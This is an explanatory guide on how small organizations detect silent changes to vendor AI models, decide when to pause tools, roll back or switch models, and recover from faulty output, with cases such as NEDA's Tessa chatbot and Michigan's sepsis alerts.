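*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that doesn't need token probabilities. It uses temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among the likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the likeliest token and so give the same answer every time. But on some inputs, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the hardware decide between them. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then chooses the same token every time.

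Border inputs are easy to find. The program sends many one-token requests three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each to record how the model normally answers. Each later check needs only three replies per input.

The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, showing that on January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The same changelog may also help explain two more changes at other hosts.

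B3IT needs only the text of replies, but the tester must be able to set the temperature to its minimum. The team searched 131 fairly cheap endpoints and found border inputs at 78% of them. The method failed at two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model generates. Like probability tracking, it checks only the start of a reply.

The costs in this table are for hourly checks of one endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as Chauvin's team calculated them in the two papers:

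| Method | Access it needs | Cost per year | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies, and a trusted batch to compare | $146 | Very small changes; requests outside the test |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 | Most endpoints don't return them; changes that appear only later in a reply |
| B3IT | Text of replies, and control of the temperature | $2.20 | Models with hidden reasoning; changes that appear only later in a reply |

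A charity can afford these tests, but it needs someone to run the software. If it uses a vendor's finished tool, it usually can't set the temperature or send the model a prompt containing only the letter "x". A specialist with an API account could test the model offered under the same name by the same host, but this would not detect changes to the vendor's instructions, filters or document search.

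#### What a detected change means

A detector sensitive enough to detect one step of training will often detect changes that no client could notice. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have been a superficial adjustment to how the service splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference between the endpoints' scores on a programming test and found only a moderate link, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in score differences.

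An alert is a reason to run the reference set. If the results hold steady, the charity can note the date and carry on. If the results drop without an alert, the manager should ask the vendor about its own instructions, filters and documents before blaming the provider. The model could still be the cause, since every detector misses some changes.

### Testing on behalf of small organizations

A village school is never going to run B3IT, and many charities will never mark 200 drafts. A body that already serves their sector, such as a national association of advice charities, a group of school districts or a hospital network, could do much of this for them. One technician with an API account could monitor every model that the members' tools depend on. Apart from the technician's salary, which would be the main expense, this would cost less than a train ticket.

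Members could also share the work of a reference set. Suppose ten charities use the same inbox assistant and each marks its answers to 20 emails before and after an update. A typical charity might see two answers get worse and one get better, which is too little to draw a conclusion from. Pooling their results would give them the 200 cases from the earlier example and a p-value of about 0.036. McNemar's test suits this arrangement because it compares each email only with itself, so it doesn't matter that some charities have harder emails or stricter markers, as long as the same people mark both rounds. But the vendor must have moved all ten charities to the new version, and none of them should change its settings between rounds.

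A shared set will contain few emails in Polish if only one member has Polish clients, so each charity should keep some cases that reflect its own work. The members would also have to rewrite the emails thoroughly, because details that seem anonymous in one office may identify a client to someone in another.

Test questions are hard to keep secret because every test shows them to the provider. If they leak onto the internet, later models may learn the answers in training, and scores will rise without any improvement in real work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an attempt to keep the questions private in August 2026, when the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested one of Google's Gemini models inside a sealed computing environment. Both sides approved the code in advance. The questions and the model's weights were encrypted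 before they went in, so AVERI never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions. An association of charities is unlikely to get the full cooperation this required from Google. It can more easily keep a third of its test cases out of routine use and run them when the usual results look too good.

Public trackers would help organizations that belong to no such body, but only if the trackers keep running. DailyBench, a volunteer effort, put five models through a standard set of questions four times a day. It closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The newer detectors would be far cheaper, but they would show only that a model had changed. Testing quality as well would add the cost of longer replies and of people to mark them.

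Providers' terms could also hinder this testing. The benchmarking clauses that Abraham and Bucknall found are unlikely to affect a charity that checks its own drafts, but an association that tests several products every week and publishes a comparison is much closer to what they describe. The association may also depend on a single API account, which the provider could close. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for testing in the public interest. Until one exists, an association should get written permission to test and to publish the results. It has some bargaining power because it can make that permission a condition of recommending a product to its members.

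## Deciding whether to pause

Marking a reference set takes hours and sorting complaints can take days, so the clinic's doctors may have to decide whether to pause their letter-writing assistant before anyone knows what is wrong with it. More faulty letters may reach patients if they wait for proof, but if they stop at the first doubt, they may spend their evenings typing letters because of a problem that doesn't exist.

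### The pause rule

The clinic should pause the tool when the harm it can expect from carrying on is greater than the cost of working without it. As a formula:

pause if p × H > C

The clinic should pause if p, the probability that the change is harmful, is higher than the break-even probability C/H. Here C is the daily cost of the fallback, and H is the harm a bad change would do each day the tool stays on.

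The numbers in this example are invented. The clinic drafts 200 letters a day. A harmful update would add six serious errors a day that the doctors miss, and each costs an average of €500 in phone calls, extra appointments and the occasional injury. H is therefore €3,000. Without the assistant, each letter takes four more minutes, which adds up to about 13 hours of staff time a day, or €800. The break-even probability is 800 ÷ 3,000, or about 27%.

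Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and the vendor confirms that it updated the assistant on Monday. With only a 10% chance of harm, the clinic is right to leave the tool on. Then several doctors complain. Complaints follow 60% of harmful updates, but also 15% of harmless ones, because some people dislike any change. Out of 1,000 updates, 100 would be harmful, and 60 of those would lead to complaints. The other 900 would be harmless, and 135 of those would lead to complaints. So 60 of the 195 updates followed by complaints, or about 31%, would be harmful (this calculation is called Bayes' rule). Since 31% is above the 27% threshold for pausing, the clinic should now pause the tool.

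The decision is close because the expected harm of carrying on is about €923 a day, only €123 more than the fallback costs. An hour-long meeting of three doctors to discuss it would cost more than that in staff time. But wrongly carrying on is the more expensive mistake. Leaving a harmful update running costs €2,200 a day more than pausing would have, while pausing for a harmless one wastes €800 a day.

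### How the answer changes with the inputs

Small changes to the example can reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Probability of harm after complaints | Break-even probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 27% | Pause |
| A bad update adds five errors a day | 31% | 32% | Carry on |
| The fallback costs €1,000 a day | 31% | 33% | Carry on |
| Complaints follow 25% of harmless updates | 21% | 27% | Carry on |
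| One update in 20 is harmful | 17% | 27% | Carry on |
| One update in five is harmful | 50% | 27% | Pause |
| Each error costs €1,000 | 31% | 13% | Pause |

A real clinic won't know exactly how many errors a bad update would add, so it should try a low and a high guess for each number it uses. If every combination gives the same answer about whether to pause, the decision is easy. If not, the clinic can look for a partial measure that disrupts work less than a full pause.

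The burden of the fallback is the easiest figure to estimate, since a half-day rehearsal will measure most of it. The estimate should include staff time, late letters and the mistakes that tired people make. The share of updates that are harmful is much harder to estimate, because the studies of silent changes measure whether a model's answers changed, not whether anyone was harmed. A clinic can start with a guess and correct it from its own log, although a handful of updates a year won't make it precise.

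The example also assumes that the clinic knows about the update. If there were only a one-in-five chance that anything had changed, the probability of a harmful change would be 2% before the doctors complained and only about 8% afterward. The clinic would then need better evidence to justify a full pause, such as several bad results from an old request that used to work.

The estimated cost of an error should include legal claims. University of Sydney (2026) describes how Air Canada refused to honor its chatbot's advice about a policy that did not exist. A customer sued and won. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for what appeared on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

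### Errors that should stop a tool at once

Some errors are so serious that people should act without doing this calculation. If a draft tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, the doctor who spots it should stop using the assistant for anything that mentions medicines and phone the person who can switch it off.

A single tenfold dosing error can be strong evidence that an update is harmful. Suppose a sound version of the assistant makes such an error on one day in 1,000, and a harmful version on one day in 20. One error would then raise the probability that the update is harmful from 10% to about 85%. The average cost of €500 per error is also too low for a mistake that could kill someone.

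The clinic can pause the tool when it makes an error that the clinic marked as never acceptable when building its reference set. For a medical practice, these errors might be a wrong drug or dose, advice to wait when a patient has emergency symptoms, or another patient's details in a letter. The list has to be short, because if it includes misspelled names, the tool will be paused every week. Doctors make dosing errors too, so having them write every letter themselves is not automatically safer. It usually makes sense to pause the affected task first and then decide about the tool's other tasks.

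### Pausing part of a tool

A deployer can often remove most of the risk without losing the whole tool:

- It can stop one task, such as drafting letters about medicines.
- It can stop one group of users. A charity might take a chatbot off its public website but let its advisers go on using it, since an adviser can recognize and discard a bad answer.
- It can require a second person to check every result before anyone acts on it.
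- It can make the tool read-only, so that it can look things up and summarize them but cannot send messages, make bookings or change records. This suits tools that act on their own. It would do little for the clinic, where the risk lies in the text itself.

Suppose that 40 of the clinic's 200 letters mention medicines and that five of the six extra errors would occur in those 40. At the 31% probability of harm, the options compare like this, again with invented numbers:

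| Option | Cost per day | Errors prevented per day if the update is harmful | Break-even probability | Expected saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause everything | €800 | 6 | 27% | €123 |
| Doctors write the 40 medicine letters | €200 | 5 | 8% | €569 |
| A second person checks all 200 drafts | €300 | 4 | 15% | €315 |

Pausing the tool only for the medicine letters is the best choice. Writing the other 160 letters by hand would cost €600 a day and prevent at most one error, so pausing the tool for them would always cost more than it saved. Any new update has a 10% chance of being harmful, which is above the break-even probability for the medicine letters. On these numbers, the doctors should write those letters themselves for the first few days after every update, even if nobody has complained.

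Pausing only some tasks works only if the clinic knows where the errors are. Doctors notice wrong doses because they look for them, but the same update may have caused errors in something they never check. If the clinic doesn't know which tasks are affected, a full pause is safer than guessing which ones still work.

Human checking is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The clinic's doctors already read and sign every letter, and they still missed the six errors. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns of automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgment would have been correct. A missing instruction is particularly hard to spot in a well-written letter. A second reader should therefore check the draft against the doctor's notes, using a short list of required points, instead of reading it for sense.

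The parcel company DPD used a partial pause in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, couldn't get its chatbot to help with a missing parcel, so he had it write a poem about how bad the company was and then swear. One post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the chatbot's AI element, but customers could still reach human operators by phone and WhatsApp. Beauchamp posted on January 18, and the chatbot seemed to be back by Monday, January 22, according to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

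DPD did not say in its statement what the update had changed or whether an outside vendor had made it. The update may not be the whole explanation, because people can often talk chatbots into behaving badly. But DPD did not need to know the cause before turning off the AI element. It already had people answering customers, so it could fall back on them easily and immediately, and every hour the AI element stayed on could have produced another embarrassing screenshot.

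### The University of Michigan's sepsis alerts

A tool may also need pausing when nobody has changed it. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital set it to alert staff at a score of 6.

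In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts. Its patients had changed, because it had canceled planned operations and was filling with people seriously ill with COVID-19. Nothing suggests that Epic had altered the model.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against records from Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the numbers three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case:

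| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | Down 35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | Up 43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

At the earlier rate, 6,634 patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day. Canceling routine operations removed healthier patients from the wards, which explains part of the higher rate but can't explain why the total number of alerts rose. For the total to rise, the patients who remained or arrived must have set off more alerts than those who left. The rise was clearest in large hospitals and less consistent in small ones.

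So the nurses were right about the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure how accurate the alerts were. Many of those patients were very sick, so the alerts may have been correct. But even a correct alert is little use to a nurse who has no time to respond. Hospitals had also built their responses to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

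The pause also carried a risk, because the model might have caught some cases that staff would miss. That risk was probably smaller than it sounds, because sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve patients' outcomes reliably, as Wong and colleagues point out. *From Algorithm to Bedside* also cites an outside test in which Epic's model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Pausing a better model would have been riskier. No one has published a comparison of how Michigan's patients fared with the alerts on and off, so we don't know whether the pause helped them.

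Wong and colleagues concluded that health systems using AI in clinical care are responsible for being able to assess and disable its alerts quickly. They still need to be able to do this with the newer version of the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in 2026. The new version performed better, but results varied widely between institutions and staff still received a large number of alerts, many of them false. The researchers advised hospitals to test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence some alerts.

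The Michigan case gives deployers a reason to read p more broadly, as the probability that the tool is now doing harm, whatever the cause. A debt-advice charity could face the same problem after a change in the law, because its assistant would keep giving the same answers even though they were now wrong.

### Tessa and the National Eating Disorders Association

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, funded researchers to build Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The company Cass ran it for NEDA as a free service. The original Tessa could give only answers that people had written in advance. Futurism, drawing on interviews in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the researchers tested this version in a six-month clinical trial before it went on NEDA's website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added generative AI, which let Tessa compose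 new answers, so people were now using a different kind of tool from the one the trial had tested.

The first known warning came in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, had screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. NEDA passed them on and the wording soon disappeared, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, says the wording was scripted and did not involve generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, says her team did not write it. If both are right, someone had added scripted text after the researchers finished, which was a reason to check everything else Tessa could say.

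Rauws says there was a second incident in early 2023, when NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines and Cass dealt with it right away. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says she doesn't know what incident he means.

In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one or two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell posted about the exchange. According to her account in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA officials called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post after she sent them screenshots. The psychologist Alexis Conason reproduced the problem. On May 30, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, NEDA announced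 it had taken Tessa down.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible for the change. Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about the new feature and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws says the change was part of a systems upgrade that NEDA's contract covered. Both could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and Cass didn't explain what this one would do. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't check what it allowed.

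NEDA acted quickly once it had the screenshots, and it was right not to wait for an explanation. Giving dieting advice to someone with an eating disorder is a serious enough error to justify a pause without weighing the harms against the benefits. The October decisions were more doubtful. NEDA and Cass removed the bad wording but left Tessa running, apparently without asking what else it might say. That might have been reasonable if the text had come from a script with one bad line, but once Tessa could compose its own answers, deleting a sentence could not prevent it from producing a similar one.

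NEDA had also weakened its fallback by deciding to close its telephone helpline. The helpline had six paid staff and about 200 volunteers, and had served nearly 70,000 people the year before. Morris reports that Tessa was due to replace the staff and volunteers on June 1. Thompson later said that the charity had made separate decisions about the helpline and the chatbot, and had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. Either way, people who lost access to Tessa that week were also losing the helpline. NEDA could still offer them a screening tool and a list of resources.

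Other organizations can also get AI through an update to software they already use. In October 2026, the Dutch government website Digital Government announced a guide to help procurement officers and system administrators assess the risks of such updates.

### Pausing too late and pausing too often

An organization can have plenty of warnings and still pause too late, because each person who has some of the evidence assumes that someone else will act on it. In NEDA's case, staff forwarded a complaint and the vendor changed some text, but the published accounts don't mention anyone whose job was to ask whether Tessa should stay on. Naming a person who can switch the tool off would solve most of this problem, but that person also needs a deadline. The clinic could decide that if nobody has made a decision by five o'clock on the day of a serious complaint, the assistant stops writing medicine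 letters until somebody does. In the invented example, discussing a harmful update for five working days while it runs would cost €15,000, while pausing for those five days would cost €4,000.

Pausing too often also causes damage, though more slowly. Suppose the clinic's vendor updates the assistant 12 times a year and the clinic pauses it every time complaints follow. With the earlier percentages, the clinic would pause it two or three times a year, and about seven in ten of those pauses would be for harmless updates. Each pause would be sensible given the evidence at the time, but the doctors would remember typing letters for nothing. The manager should tell them in advance that most pauses will turn out to be for harmless updates.

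Otherwise some doctors may stop reporting problems, since each report creates extra work for everyone. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, a review of AI in health care, notes a similar problem with automated warnings in hospitals, where staff soon ignore an alert that goes off too often. If doctors stop reporting problems, the clinic loses the evidence on which its pause rule depends. It would also miss more of the harmful updates, 40% of which already draw no complaints in the example.

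Other staff may keep reporting problems but work around the pause by pasting patients' notes into a chatbot on their own phones. The clinic would have letters written by an unknown model, with no record of them and possibly a breach of privacy. It is hard to know how common this is. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reports that 55% of Dutch municipal employees used AI tools at work without formal guidelines or support. That shows how easily staff adopt these tools by themselves, but it doesn't show that they would defy a ban.

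Partial pauses help with both problems because they leave people most of what they find useful. It also helps to give every pause a review date, so that a two-day precaution doesn't become permanent through neglect, and to tell whoever reported the problem what the investigation found. If staff are still likely to get round a pause, the clinic should count that risk among the drawbacks of the fallback. A partial restriction may prevent more harm than a complete ban if staff are more likely to follow it.

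### Legal duties to stop using a tool

Some deployers will have less freedom to weigh these costs. Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act covers organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as tools that mark exams or help decide who receives public benefits. If they have reason to think that a system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow its instructions, they "shall suspend the use of that system" (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

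The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty until December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so an update could bring an old tool under the duty. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

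Article 26(5) requires only "reason to consider" that there is a risk, which is a much lower standard than proof, and a few well-documented complaints might meet it. It also makes no exception for a deployer whose fallback is worse than the faulty tool, and it isn't clear how regulators would treat a hospital in that position. The clinic's letter assistant probably won't count as high-risk, but a tool that ranks emergency patients would.

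US federal agencies must already "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use does not meet a set of minimum practices. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued this rule in memo M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to adopt the minimum practices, which include testing before use and monitoring that can detect changes to a system after deployment. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model must test it from outside. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* reproduces a further requirement to have a plan for stopping a high-impact tool that performs poorly.

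The one-year deadline passed in April 2026, but agencies were still working with the rules in late August. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported then that the government's personnel office had advised agencies on which hiring tools were likely to fall outside the category that requires extra risk management.

Unlike Article 26(5), the memo lets an agency consider the harm that stopping would cause. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably disrupt critical work. The officer must give written reasons and renew the waiver every year. The memo binds only federal agencies, so a city council, a private hospital or a charity can use the same product without any of these duties.

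## Going back to an earlier version or another way of working

An organization that has paused a tool will usually want to go back to the version that worked. The debt-advice charity has no copy of its old inbox assistant to reinstall. The vendor may have kept its earlier instructions and software, but the model's weights are on the provider's computers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that requests to a retired model fail. Open-weight models are an exception, because another company can go on serving them.

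The charity still has several ways to get its emails answered. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Option | Who must act | Time to start | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | The charity | The same day | Staff time | Emails pile up; newer advisers lack practice |
| Restore a setting or pinned version | The vendor | Hours to days | Little, if the vendor agrees | The provider no longer serves the old model |
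| Return to templates or another rule-based tool | The charity or the vendor | A day if the tool exists, weeks if not | Writing and updating the text | Unusual cases don't fit |
| Use the same model through another host | The vendor | Days with an account there, weeks without | Engineering, and a new data-protection check | The host accepts no new customers, or runs the model differently |
| Switch to another model or product | The vendor or the charity | Weeks to months | Testing, and retraining staff | The replacement makes new mistakes |

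People usually have to cover the gap while the charity or its vendor arranges one of the others.

### Restoring the old version

A vendor can often reverse its own changes quickly. If it rewrote the assistant's instructions and kept the old text, it can restore that text in minutes, though it should test the result. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users. The charity rarely knows what has changed, so it should ask the vendor to restore everything it was running on a particular date. A vendor that keeps all its customers on one version may refuse to roll back for just one.

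If the vendor has changed the model, it can go back to the old one only until that model is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. A vendor that moved its customers to a newer model on November 16 and heard the first complaints a week later would have had seven days left to go back. Charities should ask their vendors to switch well before the retirement date, so that the old model is still available if the new one works worse.

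### Using the same model through another host

Claude 3 Haiku shows how widely retirement dates can vary. Abraham and Bucknall report a gap of 143 days between Anthropic's date and AWS Bedrock's. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* also lists later dates for six regions, and Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives its own date. A service built on top of a provider can also drop a model early. According to UT Dallas' *CometAI Deprecated Model List*, the university's AI service removed the model a month before Anthropic did.

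| Service | End date in 2026 | Compared with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| UT Dallas's CometAI | March 20 | 31 days earlier |
| Anthropic's own API | April 20 | – |
| Google Cloud | August 23 | 125 days later |
| AWS Bedrock, most regions | September 10 | 143 days later |
| AWS Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo | November 13 | 207 days later |
| AWS Bedrock in Canada | November 27 | 221 days later |

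Some other models have also stayed available on outside platforms after their developers retired them. Abraham and Bucknall found that AWS served one of Cohere's models for 338 days after Cohere retired it. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) shows that the data platform kept Claude Sonnet 3.5 until March 31, 2026, five months after Anthropic retired it.

These extra months mostly help vendors that already use the other host. Google Cloud offered Claude 3 Haiku only to existing customers after announcing its shutdown. AWS's *模型生命周期*, the Chinese version of its model lifecycle page, says that new customers cannot use models in their final "legacy" stage and that existing customers can lose access if they don't use them for a long time. The person who posted *Claude 3.5 Haiku marked as Legacy in us-west-2* on an AWS forum seems to have lost access this way and asked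 how to reactivate the model. A vendor that names a second host as its backup should send some requests there every month.

The old model may also cost more. AWS can change the price in the last months before retirement and is unlikely to approve requests for more capacity, according to HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*. Some hosts offer no extra time. On Bedrock, GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's retirement terms, according to AWS, and Claude models on Microsoft's Foundry follow Anthropic's dates.

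*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that compression and extra filters can also make the same model behave differently on another host. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 services that offered OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Scores on a hard mathematics test ranged from 41.5% to 51%, and the six services that ran a compressed version averaged nine points below the others. A simple general-knowledge test could show no difference, so a few easy questions are a poor check on a new host. The charity should run its reference set, as it would for a new model.

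### Switching to another model or product

Replacing a model takes a lot of work, even for a company that does it regularly. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how their employer, Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-center staff. Verint's products face a change like this roughly once a year.

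The team began with 11 models that had passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and cost. It tested them on public question sets and 51 of its own customer-service questions, and three people marked 146 answers by hand to check how reliable the automatic scoring was. Both of OpenAI's open models failed because they could not keep to the output format that Verint's software needed. The team dropped three others because it could not show that they were more accurate than the old model, and a fourth because it was too slow.

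Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate of the five remaining models, but it was expensive and unavailable in several regions where Verint has customers. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, the only one available in every region, and used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work involving files. So the model behind a vendor's new version may not be the one that did best in the vendor's tests. The charity can ask what the vendor tested and whether any of the tests resembled debt advice.

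If the charity changes products instead, it has to check the new vendor's terms, move its templates, train its advisers and run its reference set while the advisers answer emails by hand. It may also pay for two subscriptions until the first contract ends.

A simpler tool can be a better stopgap. The charity could use standard replies with blanks for names and dates, or a form that directs people to a page written by an adviser. A rule-based tool gives the same answer until someone edits it. It can't deal with a client whose situation nobody foresaw, and somebody has to update it when the law changes. The text can also be wrong from the start, as some of Tessa's scripted advice apparently was.

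### What a rollback does not undo

Restoring the old version does not correct letters that clients have already received or notes that staff have already saved. If the assistant uses a client's file to draft replies, the restored version may repeat errors from a faulty summary saved there.

The vendor may also have rewritten its prompts for the newer model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the developers of an application called Tursio expanded their prompts from a few lines to a page when they moved to newer models. Verint's old prompt, however, worked well with the new models, and attempts to improve it brought no clear gain. Neither case shows how well an old model works with a prompt written for its successor. Request settings can also make it harder to return to an older model. The latest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts the temperature setting, so a vendor that has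 updated its software can't restore the setting it once used with an older model.

TianPan.co's *Why Rolling Back an AI Feature Is Harder Than Rolling Back Code* warns that restoring only one part of a system can create an untested combination. The charity should therefore test a restored tool even if it worked perfectly in October.

The same blog post points out that after a rollback, users keep the habits they formed with the newer version. Suppose the newer assistant always added the right phone number, and the advisers stopped checking for it. After a rollback, they may not notice that it is missing again. The manager should tell them which version they now have and what they need to check.

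### Finding and correcting faulty work

The charity can correct the work from the faulty period in six steps:

1. Set the dates. Start just after the last draft that was definitely good, even if the first complaint came days later. End when the last person stopped using the tool.
2. List everything the tool produced between those dates, including notes that only staff see. If the charity can't export the list, the vendor may be able to.
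3. Read every item in which an error could do serious harm, beginning with the most urgent deadlines.
4. Check a random sample of the rest. If it contains a serious error, check them all.
5. Correct each error with the client, by phone first if time is short. The correction should identify the wrong sentence and give the right information, and a person should write it.
6. Correct the charity's records, but keep the original marked as wrong, in case of a complaint. Tell anyone else who received a copy.

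Suppose that from Monday to Thursday the assistant was leaving out court deadlines. The charity sent 240 replies in that time, 30 of them about court claims. At four minutes each, an adviser can check those 30 in two hours, while checking all 240 would take 16. Checking a random sample of 50 from the other 210 would take a little over three hours. If all 50 are fine, it is unlikely that more than about ten of the 210 are bad, because if 11 were bad, the sample would miss them all less than 5% of the time. Whether the charity can accept up to ten bad replies depends on the harm an error in them could cause.

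If there is no version record for the first step, the vendor may have other evidence. Anthropic, for example, lets API customers export their usage by model, which can show whether the vendor's software was still calling a model it should have stopped using.

### Returning to people, and whether they lose skill

An organization can unintentionally lose the staff who could take over from an AI tool. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), for example, had already decided to close its helpline when it had to switch off its chatbot, Tessa. Keeping the staff may not be enough if people who use a tool every day get worse at working without it.

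The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen (summarized in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The clinics used the software for some patients but not others, and the researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

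The AI may not have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that the clinics' colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. In the second period, the detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. That is lower than the doctors' earlier rate without AI, which suggests that something else had changed at the clinics.

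A Norwegian trial then found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of a similar tool:

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, including 7 with less experience |
| Colonoscopies studied | 1,443 | 5,013 |
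| Second test without AI | While doctors still used AI with other patients | After AI had been removed |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Found without AI, before | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Found without AI, later | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors have stopped using AI. Their trial could have missed a small effect, since three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. If any loss is temporary, the first days of a pause are the riskiest, because the clinic's doctors, much like the Polish ones, were relying on the tool until just before it was turned off.

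Budzyń and two co-authors have since called their study "hypothesis-generating", in a reply published alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this Polish study, so nobody can yet say with confidence that AI makes doctors worse at working without it.

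Experiments on other tasks are mixed too. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their fraction experiments, these people solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had the assistant. Those who had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints, but people chose how to use it, so their choice may not explain the difference. In a puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later worked more slowly alone than people who hadn't, but they too chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have been more likely to do so.

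*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomized experiment, found no evidence of harm after people lost access to AI, but its questions covered the task they had just done with AI, not a new one. Evidence from workplaces is more encouraging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a call-center study in which workers handled chats faster during AI outages than before they first used the tool. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban that found no significant overall effect on Italian GitHub users' work in the short period it covered.

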